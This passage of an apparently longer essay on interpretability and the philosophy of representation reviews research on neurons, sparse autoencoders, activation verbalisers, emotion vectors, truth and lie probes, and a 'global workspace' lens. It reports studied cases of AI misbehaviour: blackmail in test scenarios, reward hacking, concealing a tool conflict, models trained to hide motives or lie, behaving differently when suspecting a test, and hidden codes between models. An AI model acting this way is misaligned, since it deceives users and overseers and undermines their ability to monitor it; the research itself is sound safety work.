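Shea too accepts some indeterminacy, and says that the frog's state represents something "flyish". He expects content to be more definite when a state is used for more tasks. Some animals can learn to choose the larger of two groups across many kinds of object. Surface area or total quantity might explain their success in one setting, but only number explains it in all of them, so they represent number. By the same reasoning, if a state helps a language model answer quiz questions about Warsaw, plan train journeys there and translate news reports about it, there is more reason to say that the state represents the city than if it only helps complete a stock phrase. If the wolf detector's state has only ever been used for one task, the label "wolf" or "snow" may be more precise than the facts justify.

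## Choosing the internal units and naming what they represent

Before philosophers can argue over whether a state represents "wolf" or "snow", someone has to pick out the state. This is hard in a large network because a single layer can produce thousands of numbers for each token, and a researcher has to decide which of them, alone or in combination, to treat as one vehicle. Naming what the vehicle represents is a separate decision, and a researcher can get one right and the other wrong. For example, "wolf" may be a poor label for a well-chosen vehicle. If the vehicle combines unrelated things, no short label will fit it.

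### Neurons and directions

The simplest candidate for a vehicle is a neuron. In a language model, this usually means one of the units in a part of each layer called the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. For each token the model keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A neuron computes a single number from the stream, its activation a, and adds a fixed vector w to the stream in proportion:

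change to the stream = a × w

In many recent models a can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts w.

The alternative is a direction, which is a fixed combination of many activations. "Plural" might correspond to a rise in one activation, a smaller fall in another and slight changes in a thousand more. The emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are directions in the residual stream.

For years, many interpretability researchers preferred directions to individual neurons because the neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

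### More features than neurons

The usual explanation for polysemanticity was superposition. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, polysemanticity is an observation, while superposition is a theory of why it happens. According to the theory, a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each feature as its own direction, and these directions overlap a little.

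With n numbers, only n directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but when n is large, far more can be nearly at right angles. A toy network with two neurons could represent three features like this:

- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- boat: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by that feature's number for that neuron, adds the results and treats a negative total as zero. If the picture contains only a cat, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for cat and 0 for car and boat. If it contains a car and a boat, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and the readings for car and boat are 0.5 each instead of 1. So the code works well as long as the features rarely occur together. But the first neuron's activation changes for all three features, so nobody could label it with just one of them.

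Researchers developed sparse autoencoders to recover the hidden directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rebuild the first network's activations h as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and each f is the amount of that direction present. The dictionary usually has many more directions than h has numbers. Training penalises both the error in rebuilding h and the total size of the f values, so for any one input most of them are zero. Researchers also call the learned directions "features". They name each one by looking at the texts on which its f value is highest, which is how the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet got its name.

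### The return to neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up too early on labelling single neurons, which has little point if superposition is widespread. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of a sparse autoencoder, so switching to learned features does not make the units sparser.

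*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, makes a much stronger claim. Cammarata helped introduce the idea of superposition and now thinks he misread the evidence. The original example was a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to be spread across a set of dog neurons, stored there for later layers to read back. He now says no later neuron reads that combination. The dog neurons may have carried information about cars, but the network didn't use it in the way superposition requires.

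He also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but in the new version 99–100% were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as a single car neuron where a larger network had neurons for many specific cars. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller networks should instead have packed more unrelated features into each neuron.

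Cammarata's evidence about language models is more preliminary. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. With newer tools, Goodfire audited the open model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. It estimated that about 90% of these had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single function. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could be one function or three.

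He attributes many apparent mixtures to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Naming a unit by a common theme is risky because someone who looks for a theme can usually find one. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. That may be right, and one could test it by showing the network other V shapes, and cats with the V hidden. Among the sceptics the article cites, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the field's understanding of the inner workings of the leading models at under 0.01%. Hilton's figure and Goodfire's 90% are compatible, because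 one can label nearly every part of a machine without knowing how the parts work together. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far.

### Testing the labels by prediction

Goodfire's companion study met some of these objections by making the labels predict something. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons called experts. They tested three claims:

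- *Few neurons matter at a time.* They set the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on each run, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.
- *Each neuron has few roles.* They traced what drove each neuron and what used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.
- *Short descriptions predict activity.* AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. Using only that description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, compared with random text. Simulated activations based on the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron.

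The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because a passage about Colorado is easy to tell from a random one. A harder test would be whether a "Colorado" neuron also fires on passages about Utah. The 73% is better evidence, since it depends on predicting how strongly the neuron fires at each token. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results apply mainly to strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

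The sparsity result also came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's test also left untouched a "shared expert" that processes every token. If the shared expert's neurons are counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%.

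Nobody could read 286,000 labels to understand one word of output, but answering a contrastive question takes fewer. To explain why a model wrote "are" rather than "is", one can ignore every neuron that favours both words equally, however important it is to the model in other ways.

It is also unclear how far the results extend. Cammarata reports similar findings in open models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques work on the labs' unpublished architectures.

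### What a neuron responds to and what it adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, labelled neurons by what they add to the model's output as well as by what makes them fire. One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged only by these inputs, since hacking has little to do with the Bible, but its single effect on the output is to add "John".

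Researchers found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and by moving neurons' outputs to other layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

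The 1% figure measures what a neuron adds on a single occasion, so a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative could still pass. The figure therefore doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one meaning. The choice between labelling by input and by output resembles the dispute over the frog. Neander looks at what the state responds to and Millikan at how the rest of the system uses it, and the two approaches give different labels for the "John" neuron. The output label seems more useful for predicting what the model will write next, but predicting which texts will activate the neuron also requires the input label.

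Researchers can also compare units by how useful they are. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but they needed no labelled examples.

The right unit may be neurons in some parts of a model and directions in others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons, because the stream has a greater need for compression and overlap everywhere would create too much interference. If so, labelled neurons could explain many steps in a computation, but a researcher would still need directions to describe what the stream holds between those steps.

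### Turning activations into text

Another method avoids choosing small units. It takes all of the activations at one layer for one token and describes them in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two language models, both adapted from the model under study:

1. They run the model under study on some text and record its activations h at one token, at a layer in the middle or later part of the network.
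2. The first added model, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
3. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a new list of activations, ĥ.
4. The squared difference between h and ĥ is the rebuilding error. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce it, and makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small error.

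They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average rebuilding error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the score is 0.7. The evaluated systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective does not require descriptions to be true or even readable, so the verbaliser could develop a private code that only the reconstructor can decode. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the scores rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They later checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful information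 seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

A readable description can be false and still let the reconstructor rebuild the activations well. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the text never mentioned. A false detail that fits the theme can still help the reconstructor produce roughly the right activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims generally hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. False claims about the text remained common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

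They therefore put more trust in broad themes and claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. But these rules are based on claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects might go wrong in other ways. The verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activations don't contain.

### Checking the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

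Anthropic used this method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers checked what they found by other means.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In a transcript where the model replied in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

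In another case, the model used a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before the tool ran and then relied on its own result. A separate method, which estimates how much each sparse-autoencoder feature affects an output, supported this. It showed that features for "ends with 91" were already active before the tool ran and influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers didn't conclude that it had planned to deceive.

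They could also test a description by editing it. In a small experiment, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than before, and more often than when they added a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by promoting the inserted word. But the set-up was fragile, and the experiment apparently didn't replicate on the public version of the model.

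The most important claim was also the hardest to check. In a version of the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail anyone, and its written reasoning in one transcript never mentioned a test. Yet the description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can look up whether the model really suspected a test, so the researchers changed things that ought to make suspicion more or less likely:

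- They compared tests with real use. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged it if any description suggested awareness of a test. This flagged 4% of transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding work, and more than 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output.
- They steered the model towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The flags became more common in one case and less common in the other.
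- They rewrote test questions to look more realistic. The flags became less common or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These results make it unlikely that the verbaliser was producing its remarks about testing at random. They don't fully rule out that the activations represented "text in the style of a test" rather than "I am being tested", because realistic wording changes both. The researchers tried to write a grading prompt that would distinguish the two, and its verdicts matched their own on 97% of 186 descriptions. The rates also don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test. On the blackmail evaluation, the model's output mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did.

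A further check used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI auditor with access to the verbaliser's descriptions could discover the underlying motive without seeing the training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected the behaviours. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the deceptive model, so some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights rather than from the activations. Such text would still help an auditor, but it would be weaker evidence about what the model represented at that moment.

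### Vectors for 171 emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic chose the labels for the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before finding the vectors themselves. They started with 171 emotion words and looked for a direction to match each one. For each emotion, they averaged activations over 1,200 stories, twelve on each of 100 topics, and subtracted the overall average. They used only activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should have been apparent. They then removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text, in case these had nothing to do with emotion.

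The resulting vectors responded to more than emotion words. The "desperate" vector was active for a message about eighteen months of unemployment and an eviction notice, although the message never used the word. Similar emotions also had similar vectors. The researchers did not find this surprising, since a much simpler analysis of the words might have shown the same.

The researchers tested whether the vectors affected the model's stated preferences by asking it to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64. They used its choices to calculate an Elo rating for each activity, as for chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then added an emotion vector while the model processed half of the activities and left the other half unchanged as a control. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of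 the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, those whose activation correlated with higher ratings in the unsteered model tended to raise ratings when added.

The "desperate" emotion vector made blackmail more common, and the "calm" vector made it rarer. Emotion vectors also affected how often the model earned a high score on a test without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. So the model uses these vectors, and they influence important behaviour. It is less clear whether "desperation" is the right name for what the "desperate" vector represents.

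### Desperation or a desperate situation

The "desperate" vector might represent a kind of situation with high stakes, little time and few ways out. Desperate people are usually in such situations, and if most of the stories about desperate characters described them, the averaged activations would reflect both the emotion and the situation. Subtracting the average across all the emotions wouldn't separate the two, because stories about calm or proud characters would mostly lack such situations. Besides "desperate" itself, "urgent" and "bankrupt" were among the words that the vector made most likely, and they describe circumstances at least as well as feelings.

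A test of the "terrified" vector supports this reading. In it, a cheerful user writes that they feel great, have just taken some Tylenol and would like help getting more. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the stated dose from a safe 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, the vector became more active in the later layers, though the user sounded just as happy. They interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation rather than of the user's expressed emotion.

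Other results fit this reading less well. The vectors' activity just before the model began its reply predicted the reply's emotional tone better than their activity at the end of the user's message did (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59). The "loving" vector became more active just before the reply, whatever emotion the user had expressed. So the vectors seem to reflect the tone of the coming reply as well as the circumstances the model is responding to. Sofroniew and colleagues call them representations of emotion concepts. They found that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at the moment, and do not by themselves represent any one character's feelings over time.

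They also make the stronger claim that the model has "functional emotions". Goldenberg objects that emotions in animals reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas the vectors affect the model's output without doing this. One could accept this objection and still think that "desperation" correctly names the concept, since a novelist can represent a character's despair without feeling any.

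The blackmail results don't decide between the feeling and the situation. A model that writes a desperate character might choose blackmail, but so might one that represents the situation as nearly hopeless. To separate the two, researchers could write passages in which the feeling and the situation come apart, matched for length and avoiding emotional vocabulary:

| Passage | Prediction if the vector represents the feeling | Prediction if it represents the situation |
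|---|---|---|
| A climber is out of oxygen and calmly accepts it | low activity | high activity |
| A millionaire is frantic about losing a card game played for matchsticks | high activity | low activity |

With many such passages, plus ordinary ones in which the feeling and the situation match, they could also calculate two new vectors. A "feeling" vector would be the average for frantic characters minus the average for calm ones, with safe and dangerous situations equally common in both groups. A "situation" vector would be the average for dangerous situations minus the average for safe ones, with frantic and calm characters equally common in both. The researchers would then run the blackmail test with each vector added at the same strength, and with a random vector of the same size for comparison. The feeling vector should raise the blackmail rate much more than the situation vector if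 the feeling drives the blackmail, whereas the situation vector should have the larger effect if the situation does.

Both vectors might raise the rate about equally. Training a model to predict human writing may do little to separate the two, because people seldom write about one without the other. In that case "desperation" would be a convenient label for something less definite, much as Shea thinks the frog's state represents only something "flyish".

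## When internal states count as beliefs or goals, and whether stated reasons report them

A belief is a representation that a system treats as true and that guides what the system does, in combination with goals and other beliefs. Someone reading a novel can represent a hopeless situation without believing that anyone is in it. Similarly, even if the "desperate" vector does represent a hopeless situation, the model may not believe that its own situation is hopeless.

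One belief can explain many different actions because it combines with desires and other beliefs. A woman who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, and puts a bucket in the attic if she also believes that the roof leaks. A state inside a network whose only effect is to make "rain" more likely after "heavy" doesn't combine with other states in this way. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defined belief and desire together. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Because each definition depends on the other, the same behaviour often fits several combinations of beliefs and desires. Looking inside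 a model might narrow the choice, but researchers first have to decide what to look for.

### Four conditions on a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal marker of truth. This would be a state with which a model tags a sentence as true or false, and which it then uses in deciding what to write. They propose four conditions, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

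| Condition | A state that passes | A state that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: it is mostly right where the model should know the truth | It marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false | It does no better than a coin toss on such sentences |
| Coherence: it respects logic and ignores wording | It marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike | It marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true |
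| Uniformity: researchers can read it the same way on every subject | One direction separates true from false for both cities and numbers | The direction that works for cities is useless for numbers |
| Use: the model relies on it as one relies on a belief | Pushing "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes the model recommend a newspaper in the rain | The same push leaves its recommendation unchanged |

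Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because they ascribe beliefs to a model partly to explain why it does so well, and true beliefs explain success better than false ones. The requirement still leaves room for false beliefs, which people often have, because it applies only where the model should know the truth. Similarly, someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language would start with simple topics, such as whether it is raining, before harder ones, such as monetary policy. The weakness of the requirement is that other properties coincide with truth on settled facts, so a state that marked what most Westerners believe, or what is easy to verify online, would also meet it.

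Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but if a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the number being even, it should assign 0.3 to it being odd. But what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent, so coherence isn't enough by itself either.

Uniformity would let researchers train a probe on cities and numbers, then use it to find out what a model believes on a subject where they don't know the answer. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity in 2023, when the direction for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a pragmatic condition, and they accept that a model could track the truth in different ways on different subjects and still have beliefs in some sense. So if uniformity fails, that seems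 to be a bigger problem for measuring a model's beliefs than for the claim that it has any.

Use is the hardest condition to test. If researchers change a model's representation of a subject from singular to plural, they know which verb form to expect. The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict because it depends on the model's goal. A model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive both do better if they know the truth, but they write different things. The umbrella test avoids this problem because its prompt supplies the goal by stating that the person doesn't want to get wet.

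### What truth probes can read

Researchers who rely on accuracy as their only condition can end up with truth probes that fail on negated statements. Azaria and Mitchell developed their probes this way in 2023, using sentences that contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they had given the probes some training on other negated sentences.

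Some scores were below chance, which is more informative than scores of 50% would have been, because it suggests that the probes had learned something that correlates with truth in plain sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. They may have learned whether the words usually occur together, as "Paris", "capital" and "France" do with or without "not" in the sentence.

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect lies, using activations from honest and deceptive prompts. They reported catching at least 96% of lies, with false alarms on 1% of honest answers. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving found a discrepancy in how the released code set the alarm threshold. After they corrected it, the probes caught 73.2% of lies.

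Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, define a lie as a false statement by a system that believes it to be false. Anyone testing a lie detector therefore needs independent evidence of what the system believes. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might be lying, but it might also have come to believe the claim, or be producing the words by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of these models believed their supposed lies were false.

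They therefore trained 13 models of their own, whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. One model's hidden belief is that the user is female. If the user asks whether it knows their gender, it says it doesn't. But if the user asks it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it writes *je suis allée*, with the feminine ending. This is good evidence of a belief by Stalnaker's definition, because the same information guides both the grammar and the denial. On new tasks where the user's gender was relevant, the models built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted 78% of the time on the gender they had been taught.

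The researchers compared lies by these models with lies by ordinary models that had simply received an instruction to lie. Their measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.50:

| Detector | Told to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself, as in the 2025 work | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply when asked "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
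| Classifier using the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Some of the fall comes from the alarm threshold, since the probe on the answer itself still scored a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time. But an auditor who doesn't know which answers are lies has no obvious way to find a better threshold.

A separate language model that read the written reasoning as well as the answer did best, at 0.82. That score is partly an artefact, because Cooney and colleagues kept only runs in which the reasoning showed the belief. The problem is hard to avoid, since finding out what a model really believes is already a kind of lie detection. They conclude that current detectors might help auditors who also use other methods, but can't support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has that goal, with 95% probability".

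Role-play also makes it unclear whether a probe should detect the model's beliefs or the character's. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. If a model playing a conspiracy theorist writes that the Moon landings were faked, one could call this a falsehood told by the model or a sincere statement by the character. A probe that tracked the character's beliefs would measure something real, but it would not help someone trying to catch false statements.

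### Degrees of belief and readiness to act

People hold beliefs with more or less confidence, and it would be useful to know how confident a model is. Keeling and Street argued in 2025 that all three of the usual ways to measure this are unreliable, as Millière and Buckner report:

- *Asking the model.* The figure it gives depends partly on the random choice of tokens.
- *Repeating the question and counting the answers.* The count depends on settings that the user controls. One of these, the temperature T, replaces each probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two answers have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the model gives the first in 80% of runs at T = 1 but in 94% at T = 0.5, although nothing inside the network has changed.
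- *Reading the output probabilities.* These belong to tokens and not to claims. A model might give "Warsaw" a probability of 0.6 and "The" a probability of 0.3, where "The" would begin the sentence "The capital is Warsaw".

These are problems of measurement, so they leave open that models have definite degrees of belief which nobody can yet read.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models' internal states satisfy the main philosophical conditions on representation. They are less confident that models have beliefs and desires, and they leave open whether models have robust dispositions to act. Coding agents provide some of the best evidence for such dispositions. A coding agent divides a task into parts, writes a plan, tests its code and changes course when a test fails, and it is natural to describe this behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. However, Goldstein and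 Levinstein note that the user supplies the agent's goal, that each session starts afresh, and that training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies that different prompts bring out.

The points about the user's goals and the blank slate seem weak, since employees take on goals from their employers and people with amnesia still have beliefs. The patchwork is a more serious problem, because if a slight rewording changes what a model does, no single set of desires explains its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or perhaps a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the varied answers, and the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. To test the second suggestion, researchers would need to measure a model's beliefs separately from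 its statements, which the lie detectors failed to do reliably.

The philosopher David Chalmers's programme of "propositional interpretability" aims to explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, which are claims such as "the user is female". He tries to do this without first settling whether models have minds like ours, so he uses generalised attitudes that need not share every feature of human belief and desire. Even a thermostat could have such attitudes, since it registers that the room is at 17°C, has a target of 20°C and turns on the heating.

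The method Chalmers wants would have to identify attitudes, such as belief, as well as concepts. The statement "The user is female" and the question "Is the user female?" involve the same concepts, but only someone who accepts the statement has a reason to write the French feminine participle *allée*. Most labels that researchers give to internal states, such as "desperate" or "Golden Gate Bridge", name a concept but not an attitude.

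### A goal inside a maze-solver

Goals raise a similar difficulty. The philosopher Patrick Butlin distinguishes pursuing a goal from having a desire. On Stalnaker's definition, a desire has to work together with beliefs that can change. A heat-seeking missile pursues its target by turning towards heat, but that mechanism alone would not let it abandon the hottest object in view on learning that the object was a decoy.

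Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, located a goal inside a small network that moves a simulated mouse through mazes. During training, the mazes always had cheese near the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels (grids of activations laid out like a map of the maze) that tracked the cheese's location. By changing the values in these channels, they could partly redirect the mouse to squares they chose.

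This is strong evidence that the network used the channels to steer towards cheese, but it is less clear that the channels hold a desire. Changing them could be described as giving the mouse a new goal, or as leaving its goal alone and giving it a false belief about where the cheese was. Testing this would require a network that used the location of the cheese for several purposes, such as approaching the cheese when hungry and avoiding it when told the cheese was poisoned. If changing the location represented in the channels affected both behaviours, the channels would be carrying something more like a belief.

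### Representations that a model can put into words

A language model can use one piece of information for many purposes, and can be asked what it is thinking about. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) examines whether the representations a model is ready to put into words differ from its other representations. It is inspired by a neuroscience theory that the brain does most of its processing in separate specialised systems, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning only when it enters a shared "workspace". The study takes no position on whether models have experiences.

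The researchers' method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in the activations for each token in the model's vocabulary:

1. They take the activations h at one layer and calculate how a tiny change in them would alter the final layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones. These rates of change form a table of numbers called a Jacobian.
2. They average the Jacobians over many positions in a thousand pieces of text, which gives a single table J for the layer.
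3. They apply J to the activations from any new input, then apply the model's own last step W, which turns final activations into a score for each token:

scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, as the model does before its last step. A high score for "spider" means that activations like these tend to make the model output "spider" at some point, though not necessarily right away. The averaging removes effects specific to one context, such as a prompt in which unrelated activity happens to lead to the word.

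The lens might only reveal a by-product of decisions made elsewhere in the network. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the study, compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To rule it out, the researchers swapped the strengths of two directions in the activations and left everything else unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had chosen a sport without naming it, and "soccer" was high on the lens's list. After the researchers swapped "soccer" for "rugby", the model answered "rugby".

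The same method works on steps that the model never writes down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" along the way. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to "6". Across 50 questions with a hidden step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

They also swapped the representation of "France" for that of "China" in prompts that asked about the country's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to suit China. One representation was therefore used in several computations, as a belief should be. Swaps were less reliable across a wider range of concepts, with 76 of 192 succeeding, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present before the swap.

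These directions account for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's activity in any layer. To test whether they matter more than the rest, the researchers averaged activations to get a separate representation of each hidden step, then split it into the part that the lens's directions could reproduce and the remainder. Swapping the lens's part changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from affecting the lens's directions further on.

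The lens can also reveal plans. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" before the model had begun the second line. Swapping it for "light" made the line end in "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it. In another test, the model had to choose A or B after learning the outcome of its last choice. The lens showed words such as "repeat" after a good outcome and "switch" after a bad one, and swapping them reversed the choice. These plans cover only a single line or move, but they show that a model can settle on an action before taking it.

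### When a report and a behaviour come apart

The study found that not everything a model does depends on representations it can report, so asking a model why it acted may not reveal the cause. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

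So the model's report was wrong about the information guiding its writing. The model wasn't lying, at least in Cooney and colleagues' sense, because the swap had changed the representation it reported from. The researchers found a similar division when they prevented the model from using its most active lens directions. It could still classify the sentiment of a text or find an answer in a passage, but its accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to near zero. They accept that well-practised misbehaviour might also bypass these directions, and a model that misbehaved in this way might have nothing to report.

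As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails in the blackmail test, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" early on, then "leverage" when the model read about the affair and "survival" when it read that it would be replaced. When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and about two dozen related words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180.

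This suggests that something like a belief that the situation was a test helped to prevent blackmail in those 13 runs. Other factors must have helped too, because in most of the other runs the model still refused, and gave ethical reasons. The lens also has the limitation that Chalmers's programme is meant to overcome, since it produces words, and "fake" could be part of "this is fake", "this might be fake" or "suppose this were fake". The effect on blackmail suggests that the model accepted to some degree that the situation was fake, since merely entertaining the idea would give it less reason to behave differently.

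### What written reasoning can establish

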